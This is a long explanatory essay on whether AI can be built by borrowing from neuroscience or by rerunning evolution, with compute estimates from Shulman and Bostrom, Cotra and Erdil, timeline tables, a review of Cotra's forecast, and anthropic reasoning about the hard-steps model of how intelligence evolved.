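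A convolutional network applies the same filter all over an image. A 5-by-5-pixel filter fits into a 28-by-28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. With separate weights for each position, the network would need 14,400 weights, but a shared filter needs only 25. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings suggested the layers of local detectors, but sharing the weights was an engineering choice, since neurons have no obvious way to copy a synapse's strength to hundreds of other places. Evolution has produced something similar, though. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, compares the repeated wiring of the fly's eye to a convolutional network designed specially for flight.

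Ideas about temporal-difference learning passed in both directions between neuroscience and AI. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to experiments in which animals learn to associate one event with another. An animal that has learned that a bell predicts food can then learn to value a light that predicts the bell, even if the light never comes with food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explained this by supposing that the animal learns from changes in its predictions, without waiting for the reward.

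In the simplest version, the error is the reward received now, plus the reward expected from here on, minus the reward expected a moment ago. Suppose a bell rings at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. At first the animal doesn't expect the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the bell raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error at the bell is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons behave much like this. They fire at an unexpected reward, later fire at the signal that predicts it, and fall quiet when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The neuroscientists interpreted their recordings using an equation that computer scientists had already developed for a puzzle from psychology.

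DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program combined several borrowed ideas. It learned from temporal differences, and it stored past moments of play and trained on them later, much as the hippocampus, a region important for memory, seems to replay recent experience. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone calls this program perhaps the high point of optimism about learning from the brain.

Today's leading language models are based less closely on the brain. They still use simple connected units, and their developers train them further by reinforcement, an idea with roots in animal learning. They also use attention, a mechanism that selects which parts of the input matter to each calculation. Hassabis and colleagues link attention in AI to research on how people and other primates focus on one thing at a time. But the transformer, the design behind these models, compares all the words in a passage in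 parallel, and Marblestone says the brain had little influence on it. He told Patel that language models don't even use value functions, the estimates of future reward on which temporal-difference learning depends. This is slightly overstated, since some methods developers have used to train models on human ratings do include them.

The resemblance is even weaker in the details. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists several differences. For example, real neurons send spikes instead of continuous values, and artificial networks may have hundreds of layers, while signals in the brain often have time to cross only a few synapses before the body must act. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019), how the brain might implement backpropagation is an open question. Modern AI took its basic components from neuroscience long ago, but most of its recent progress came from more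 computing power, more data and engineers' own designs.

### Neuroscience tested on a microprocessor

Borrowing may have slowed partly because neuroscientists don't yet have methods for finding the brain's principles. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some of the field's standard methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. A detailed simulation let them record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors and switch off any of them. The behaviours they studied were the first moments of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

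Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one by one and found some whose loss stopped only one game from starting. Each of these transistors did some small, general job, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

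Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no special role in producing it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip revealed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these had little to do with how the chip processes information. A statistical search for shared patterns did better, finding the clock signal and the signal that controls reading and writing. But none of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers, circuits that add them and circuits that decode instructions. More data wouldn't have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had nearly all there was.

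Neuroscientists can reply that brains differ from chips in ways that make them easier to study by these methods. The processor could run any program, and the games' programs were stored in memory outside it, whereas a brain stores much of what it learns in its own connections. Brains also tolerate the loss of individual cells, and damage to one area often has a specific effect. Patients who lose a particular face-processing area, for instance, have permanent trouble with faces. Hubel and Wiesel made the discoveries behind convolutional networks by recording which stimuli make a cell fire, the same approach that misled Jonas and Kording when they applied it to the chip.

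This is a good reply for vision, where researchers can control exactly what an animal sees. It is less convincing for reasoning or planning, where they don't know what the relevant neurons respond to and have no independent way to check an explanation. Jonas and Kording's experiment is a reason to distrust a supposed principle until someone has built a machine that works because of it, though it doesn't show that neuroscience will fail.

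### The bitter lesson and the aeroplane

Even if neuroscientists find the brain's principles, engineers may not need them. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use ever more computing power eventually did much better. The success of language models soon afterwards persuaded many people in AI that Sutton was right.

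Sutton's lesson counts more against borrowing specific details of the brain than against borrowing a general learning method. On his account, more computing power tends to make details such as Zador's innate circuits and Byrnes's hand-written rewards unnecessary. But Sutton himself helped to develop temporal-difference learning from the study of animals, and he still takes squirrels as a model. He also acknowledged in his essay that modern vision systems keep the idea of convolution. He drew the lesson from a few decades of research in which computing rapidly became cheaper, and it may hold less well for tasks such as controlling a robot, where data are expensive to collect.

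A similar objection is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Zador answers that aeroplanes and birds do different jobs. An aeroplane flies faster and carries more, but it can't dive into the sea for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a very particular set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match them all.

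Zador is right that engineers have to say which abilities they want before they can decide what to copy. But his conclusion doesn't follow, since two different mechanisms can often do the same job. Language models are also a problem for his argument. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that scaling up the methods of the time didn't seem likely to achieve the intelligence of a dog or a mouse. Networks have since improved enormously in language and reasoning, mostly through scale. Zador could reply that they learned from text produced by human brains, and that walking, climbing and handling objects are a better test.

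Zador and others proposed such a test in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal has to interact with the physical world as skilfully as the real one. They chose this because all animals share abilities that evolved over more than 500 million years, while language and board games are human specialities. An artificial mouse that passed wouldn't by itself show that borrowing from the brain had worked, since its makers might have trained an ordinary network on a huge amount of simulated movement.

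A fairer comparison would give two teams the same computing power and the same experience to learn from, and let only one of them use a principle from the brain. The case for borrowing would be much stronger if that team's system learned the same skills from a hundredth of the data, and if this advantage disappeared when the principle was removed but lasted as both systems grew. If the advantage shrank with scale, as Sutton's lesson predicts, or if ordinary networks reached the skill of a real animal first, engineers would have little reason to wait for neuroscience. They might also invent the principle themselves and learn only later that the brain uses it. Hawkins or Byrnes could then be right about how the brain works without having helped anyone build AI.

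## How much computation evolution used

Engineers who can't copy the brain or work out its principles might still search for intelligence through a process like evolution, if they had enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing power this would take. Published estimates range widely, from about 10³⁵ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, mostly because people disagree about what a rerun of evolution would have to include.

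### Counting neurons

In an evolutionary algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes most of the computing. Testing a candidate mind would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms. They started with the world's 10¹⁹ insects and gave each one 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, although most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

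The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. One that realistically reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and dividing the neuron into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude. A model that treats whole groups of neurons together might need two or three orders of magnitude less per neuron than the simple one. Simulating a neuron could therefore take anywhere from 1 to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

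Shulman and Bostrom imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running everything a billion times faster than life. Their inputs give:

- at the low end, 10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s
- at the high end, 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

They gave the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure is right, but the lower one is a thousand times too low, since it implies that simulating a neuron takes only a thousandth of an operation per second. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach, because the fastest supercomputer of the time reached only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

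These figures are rates, while the computation used to train an AI system is a total. Multiplying the corrected range by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives six estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. One of them, the evolution anchor, equals all the computation that nervous systems have done since they first appeared.

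She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. She assumed that our average ancestor over that time was tiny, with about as much brainpower as a nematode, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any one time. She allowed each of them 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per second for each synapse. The total is 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

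Adding humans would make little difference. Cotra assumed that a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so seven billion people do 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there have been billions of people for only a moment of evolutionary time. (Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own report has 10⁴¹.)

Her figure is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is partly a coincidence. Her 10,000 FLOP/s for a worm with 302 neurons is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would have done about 10⁴³ FLOP in a billion years.

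Cotra counts worms that aren't our ancestors as stand-ins for the small animals that were. But natural selection among our ancestors acted within one species at a time, and a single species is unlikely to have had 10²¹ members. If our ancestral species usually had 10¹² members, the total would fall to 10³² FLOP. An engineer couldn't count on this reduction, though, because nobody would know at the start of the search which species to follow.

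Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% weight because she thought something that used less computation would probably work. Three of her other estimates assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computing as a human brain. These estimates differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell how well it did.

| Basis of the estimate | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
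| One person's learning over a lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Large network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Large network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Large network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than evolution | None given | 10% |

The anchor matters more as an upper bound. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used would be enough. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. On her estimate, the world's nervous systems do that much in a hundredth of a second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Animal populations also grew as large as their habitats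 could feed, and an engineer could probably manage with far fewer animals.

She also saw reasons the anchor might be too low. For example, simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computing than simulating their few neurons. She therefore left the estimate at 10⁴¹, although she believed there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution. She acknowledged that this was a judgment, and she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others.

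### The cost of an environment

Cotra's estimate of how much computation evolution used counts only the computation in animals' brains. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects the main criticisms of her estimate, including Nuño Sempere's argument that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings.

Sempere's own examples require little computation. A computer that runs the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one that simulated Earth's atmosphere performed about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running these machines for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total. But one copy of Minecraft couldn't provide an environment for 10²¹ animals.

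Giving the environment as much computing as all the brains, or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would only double the anchor. Spread over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this provides 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, roughly the power of a graphics card. That seems enough for a detailed virtual landscape, but it amounts to only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm for everything the worm touches and smells. If every worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

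The highest estimate comes from the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which proposes simulating evolution molecule by molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the sum as 10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP. This assumes one operation per atom per second, which is probably far too few. The sum estimates the computation needed to copy nature in detail, but nobody has given a good reason to think that evolving intelligence requires that much detail. Shulman and Bostrom mention that robot bodies could let simulated creatures use the real world instead of a simulated environment. But robots would have to operate in real time, so an engineer couldn't speed up their evolution a billionfold.

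The relevant world is the simplest one in which intelligence would evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this problem and made little progress. Cotra expected an environment to take much less computation than the system learning in it. That is true of a language model, whose environment is mostly stored text, but it is a guess for a population of evolving animals.

### Limits based on energy

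Ege Erdil tried to avoid these guesses by starting from Earth's energy supply. Computing uses energy, and Landauer's principle sets the minimum needed to erase one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, or three degrees above absolute zero, that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the sun each year, enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe how Erdil reduced this figure:

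- by two orders of magnitude, because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and the minimum rises with temperature
- by two or three, because a FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures
- by four or five, because real systems use far more energy than the minimum
- by two or three, because most of the energy played no part in evolution

He estimated about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt's own estimate has an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

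They then looked for a tighter limit. Most sunlight powers no computation, so they argued that the average joule reaching Earth produces fewer FLOP than a joule used by a person. This gave a ceiling of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the energy consumption of the human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ based on that of the whole body. Both ceilings are slightly below Cotra's anchor. They put their best guesses lower still, at 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

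These ceilings don't seem to follow from the method they describe. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Earth absorbs 4 × 10³³ joules of sunlight in a billion years, so the ceiling should be about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than three million times their figure. They must have used other inputs or counted only a tiny part of the sunlight. If they counted only part of it, their result depends on a guess about how much energy evolution used, so it isn't a firm limit. The brain's speed is also uncertain. One method in a report published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

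Even a correct limit of this kind would apply only to nature's own computation. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. They also doubt that FLOP are a sensible measure of what evolution achieved. GPT-4 can do much more than a worm, yet training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to two seconds of evolution on Cotra's estimate.

### How long it would take to close the gap

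According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such estimates are often rough. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Companies may also have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Grok 4, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. At fivefold growth, which adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the gap would close in about 20 years (14.3 ÷ 0.7). The table gives the same calculation for other rates and estimates. Its first row uses Shulman and Bostrom's figure for how fast ordinary computers were improving.

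| Growth in computation | Years to 10⁴¹ FLOP (Cotra) | Years to 10⁴⁵ (Erdil) | Years to 3 × 10⁵¹ (top of Shulman and Bostrom's range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 6.7 years | 96 | 123 | 166 |
| Fourfold every year | 24 | 30 | 41 |
| Fivefold every year | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| Sixfold every year | 18 | 24 | 32 |

Counting from Grok 4's release in 2025, fivefold annual growth would reach Cotra's anchor in the mid-2040s, but that growth almost certainly won't last that long. If hardware improves tenfold every 6.7 years, it will supply only about three of the 14 orders of magnitude needed in 20 years, and most of the rest would have to come from companies spending more. A run that cost $100 million today would then cost more than 10¹⁹ dollars, over a hundred thousand times the world's annual output. Even a computer as efficient as the brain would also need 2 × 10²⁷ joules for 10⁴¹ FLOP, as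 much energy as Earth absorbs from the sun in 500 years.

Growth in training compute may slow much sooner. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add more chips to compensate. Without that third, compute would grow roughly threefold a year instead of fivefold, and reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 31 years.

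A plain rerun of evolution is therefore out of reach for the foreseeable future, and the argument depends on how much computation engineers could save by avoiding the waste in natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom's three possible savings are 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. Saving five would cut Cotra's anchor to 10³⁶ FLOP, about 13 years away at fivefold annual growth, and saving ten would cut it to 10³¹, about six years away. Saving 25 would leave 10¹⁶, which a pair of V100 chips could do in under two minutes. If so little computation were enough, someone would surely have evolved a mind by accident, so a saving of 25 is believable only for the highest estimates of evolution's total. It would reduce 3 × 10⁵¹ to 3 × 10²⁶, less than Grok 4's training took. The size of the saving is at least as uncertain as evolution's total, and nobody has found a good way to estimate it.

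### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we can learn almost nothing from estimates like these about when AI will arrive. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an invented dialogue. It opens in 1988, when Moravec announces that he projects human-level AI for about 2010 in his book *Mind Children*, and an imaginary Yudkowsky replies that such a prediction is very hard to get right.

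Yudkowsky mainly argues that the computation an AI needs depends on its builders' method. The amount may be vastly more than biology needed if they don't know how to build a mind, or vastly less if they have a better method. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he compares extrapolating from current algorithms to expecting Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 if it ran on a big enough computer. He expected new methods to bring AI sooner than Cotra forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite a comparison from Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when spaceships will arrive from how fast ships are getting bigger.

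Carl Shulman replied that progress in AI software has mostly depended on the computing power available. On this view, researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they get computers that can run them, so computing power is a reasonable basis for forecasts even if the algorithms keep changing.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against using the evolution anchor to predict a date, but weaker against using it as an upper bound, because a better method would only lower the amount of computation needed. The upper bound could still be too low, since a search that always gets stuck won't succeed with any amount of computation. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 would not get stuck in this way, and she gave a 10% chance that the amount of computation evolution used wouldn't be enough.

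### What Cotra's forecast got right and wrong

Cotra combined her estimates with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms. She estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by the end of the century.

In his 2026 review, Alexander credits her with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that progress would be fairly smooth and measurable. She also came close on how quickly companies would increase their spending and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her biggest mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year. According to figures from Epoch AI, efficiency tripled each year.

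Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition for this part of the forecast. It found that in 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly measure progress towards something nobody has built. Alexander says later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress.

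Alexander combines growth in computation and in efficiency into a single measure, effective compute. It would grow 3.6-fold a year under Cotra's assumptions and 10.7-fold under the newer Epoch AI figures. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude would take almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Tom Davidson later built a model on Cotra's, and when John Crox put the newer figures into it, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

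The evolution anchor contributed little to the forecast's error. Alexander reports that the very high and very low estimates roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a neural network that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the forecast. He can't tell whether averaging worked as Cotra intended or she was lucky.

Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but that the new method Yudkowsky thought might bring it hasn't appeared. From 2024, language models improved faster once developers had them reason at length before answering. One could argue that this was the new method, but Alexander considers the change too small to count.

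He judges Cotra's date against what forecasters now expect. AGI hasn't arrived, so neither her date nor the recalculated date of 2030 has been tested. The 2030 date still relies on a guess about how much computation AGI needs, and better data on growth can't correct that guess.

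## Whether the evolution of human intelligence was a lucky accident

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP and the rival estimates all cover a single run of evolution, on a planet where it produced human-level intelligence. If that happens on only one in a million planets with life, an engineer repeating evolution blindly should expect to need about a million runs, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments therefore depend on the assumption that intelligence was "not hard" for evolution, meaning that it evolves on most planets with life.

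The fact that human intelligence evolved doesn't show whether it was likely to. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, anyone able to wonder about the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only make observations from places where observers exist.

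The bias doesn't affect everything that evolved. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it here. Suppose we at first think it equally likely that sonar appears on 1% or on 100% of planets with civilisations. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times more probable than the first. We can't do the same calculation for intelligence, because every planet with a civilisation has it.

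### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence at all. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person gets a separate room, numbered from 1. Everyone is told these rules, but nobody can see into the other rooms. You see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

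Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of, such as all humans. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Once you learn that you are in one of those ten rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

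Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number you should think tails a hundred times more likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of a hundred. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails each have a probability of 50%.

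Shulman gives an example that makes self-indication seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. But people who don't get a call still exist and could notice that their phones didn't ring, whereas people God doesn't create never exist to notice anything. Opponents of self-indication can say that this makes the cases different.

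The two assumptions give very different answers about the evolution of intelligence. If we use self-sampling and count ourselves among all evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either easy or hard evolution, because every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. With self-indication, someone who started out undecided should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than hard evolution, because it would produce that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

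Self-indication favours hypotheses that produce many observers in our situation, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens, rather than hypotheses that make evolving intelligence as easy as possible. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. And if civilisations were common and able to spread, one of them might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. So self-indication favours explanations in which intelligent life often evolves but rarely travels between stars. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

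Some people reject self-indication because it makes us nearly certain about a question in biology while almost ignoring the biological evidence. It also has a well-known problem with infinity. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us. Self-indication multiplies that chance by infinity, so the astronomer has to become certain of it without making any astronomical observations, a conclusion that defenders of self-indication accept.

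Self-sampling has its own weakness, since its answer can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. If you count only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads goes back to 50%. But under self-sampling, evidence from Earth's history can still bear on the question. The rest of that evidence matters mainly to people who accept self-sampling, since those who accept self-indication can already reject the objection to the evolutionary argument.

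### Carter's argument from the lifetime of the Sun

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our arrival that intelligence is very rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and Carter took the Sun's lifetime, about 10 billion years, as the time available for life on Earth. Nobody knew how long evolution needs on average to produce intelligence, but Carter saw no reason for that time to be related to a star's lifetime. It was therefore odd that the time humans took to appear was within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime.

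He considered three explanations. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars burn out, we should have found ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is a coincidence, which he thought implausible. He preferred the third explanation, that it usually takes far longer. Almost every star then dies before intelligence evolves on its planets, and in the few exceptions, intelligence most probably appears late in the star's life. On this view, if we were extremely lucky, we should expect to have arrived late.

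The argument depends on how we initially spread probability over the average time intelligence takes to evolve. If every order of magnitude from a million to 10²⁰ years is equally likely, a match with the Sun's lifetime looks like a remarkable coincidence, because only one of the fourteen orders of magnitude lies between 1 and 10 billion years. Someone with a good reason to expect evolution to take billions of years would be much less surprised, and wouldn't have to conclude that intelligence is rare.

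Carter supposed that the improbability came from a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions that would take longer on average than the planet remains habitable. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the development of the brain.

### Why the chance of success grows as a power of time

Suppose a planet has a small, constant chance c per billion years of making one hard step. After t billion years, the chance that it has done so is about ct, so doubling the time doubles the chance. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a blog post by Hanson, calls this a "try-try" step, because random variations keep occurring until one works.

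Suppose the planet needs two such steps in order, with chances c₁ and c₂. The chance that both happen by time t is about c₁t × c₂t, but they happen in the right order only half the time, so the chance of finishing is about c₁c₂t²/2. With n steps, there are n! possible orders, and the chance is about c₁c₂...cₙtⁿ/n!. The chance of finishing therefore grows as tⁿ. Doubling the time multiplies it by 2 for one step and by 128 for seven.

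We can work out when the lucky planets finish without knowing how hard each step is. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the share of successful planets that finish by time t is the chance of finishing by t divided by the chance of finishing by T. The unknown values of c and the n! cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ.

### Hanson's locks

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) works out what the history of a lucky planet should look like, using an illustration that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying random combinations without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Hardly anyone opens all five in time, and we hear only from those who do.

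In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take roughly their usual time. The three hard ones each take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, although the hardest normally takes a hundred times as long as the easiest of them. If we replaced one with a lock that took a million years on average, it would still take about as long in a successful attempt. A harder lock makes success rarer, but people who succeed must have opened it within the hour. They open the hard locks at times spread almost at random over the hour, so the average gaps between those times are similar to each other and to the average time left at the end.

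This weakens a popular argument that life begins easily, which is based on its appearance within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. If several more hard steps had to follow in time to produce us, life on Earth would have needed to start early, however unlikely it was to start at all. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) summarises a statistical analysis by Spiegel and Turner, who found that life's early start is compatible with both a near-certain and an astronomically improbable origin, so the answer depends mostly on the assumptions one starts with.

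We can learn more from the time left on Earth, because it limits the number of hard steps. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable long before it burns out. Shulman and Bostrom put the habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, so we arrived 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of the way through. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish this early. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps (n), along with the average time left, which is 5.5 billion years divided by n + 1.

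| Hard steps | Average time left when intelligence evolves | Successful planets with at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 13 | 390 million years | 5.5% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. That limit seems too strict, since something that happens on a fifth of successful planets is hardly surprising. Even with thirteen steps, the share stays just above the conventional 5% cut-off. The limit also depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.9 billion more years, which would reduce the share for seven steps to about 8%. But no plausible change to these numbers would allow hundreds of hard steps.

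The model rules out a history in which our ancestors' brains needed one wildly improbable improvement after another for hundreds of millions of years. It doesn't limit how improbable any one step was, so a single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's timing very well. It also doesn't limit the number of easy steps, provided that together they don't take too long.

The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last made us human. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 million ÷ 4.4 billion, or 0.8%. Shulman extends the claim to all of primate history, which he puts at 55 to 85 million years. Over 85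 million years the chance rises to about 11%, so the extended claim is much less secure.

There may still have been one hard step after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and it could have been extremely hard. We have some reason to look for one there, because the model predicts that observers should appear soon after the last hard step. Shulman notes that AI developers might then get little warning, since they could build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee and still be missing whatever made humans possible. If every hard step came earlier instead, that would be better news for engineers, because they don't have to start life or invent multicellular bodies.

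### What the timing can't detect

The calculations assume that early failures don't prevent intelligence from evolving later on the same planet. *New Hard Steps Results*, another of Hanson's posts, reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the model to histories with many branching paths and found much the same pattern, though he warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

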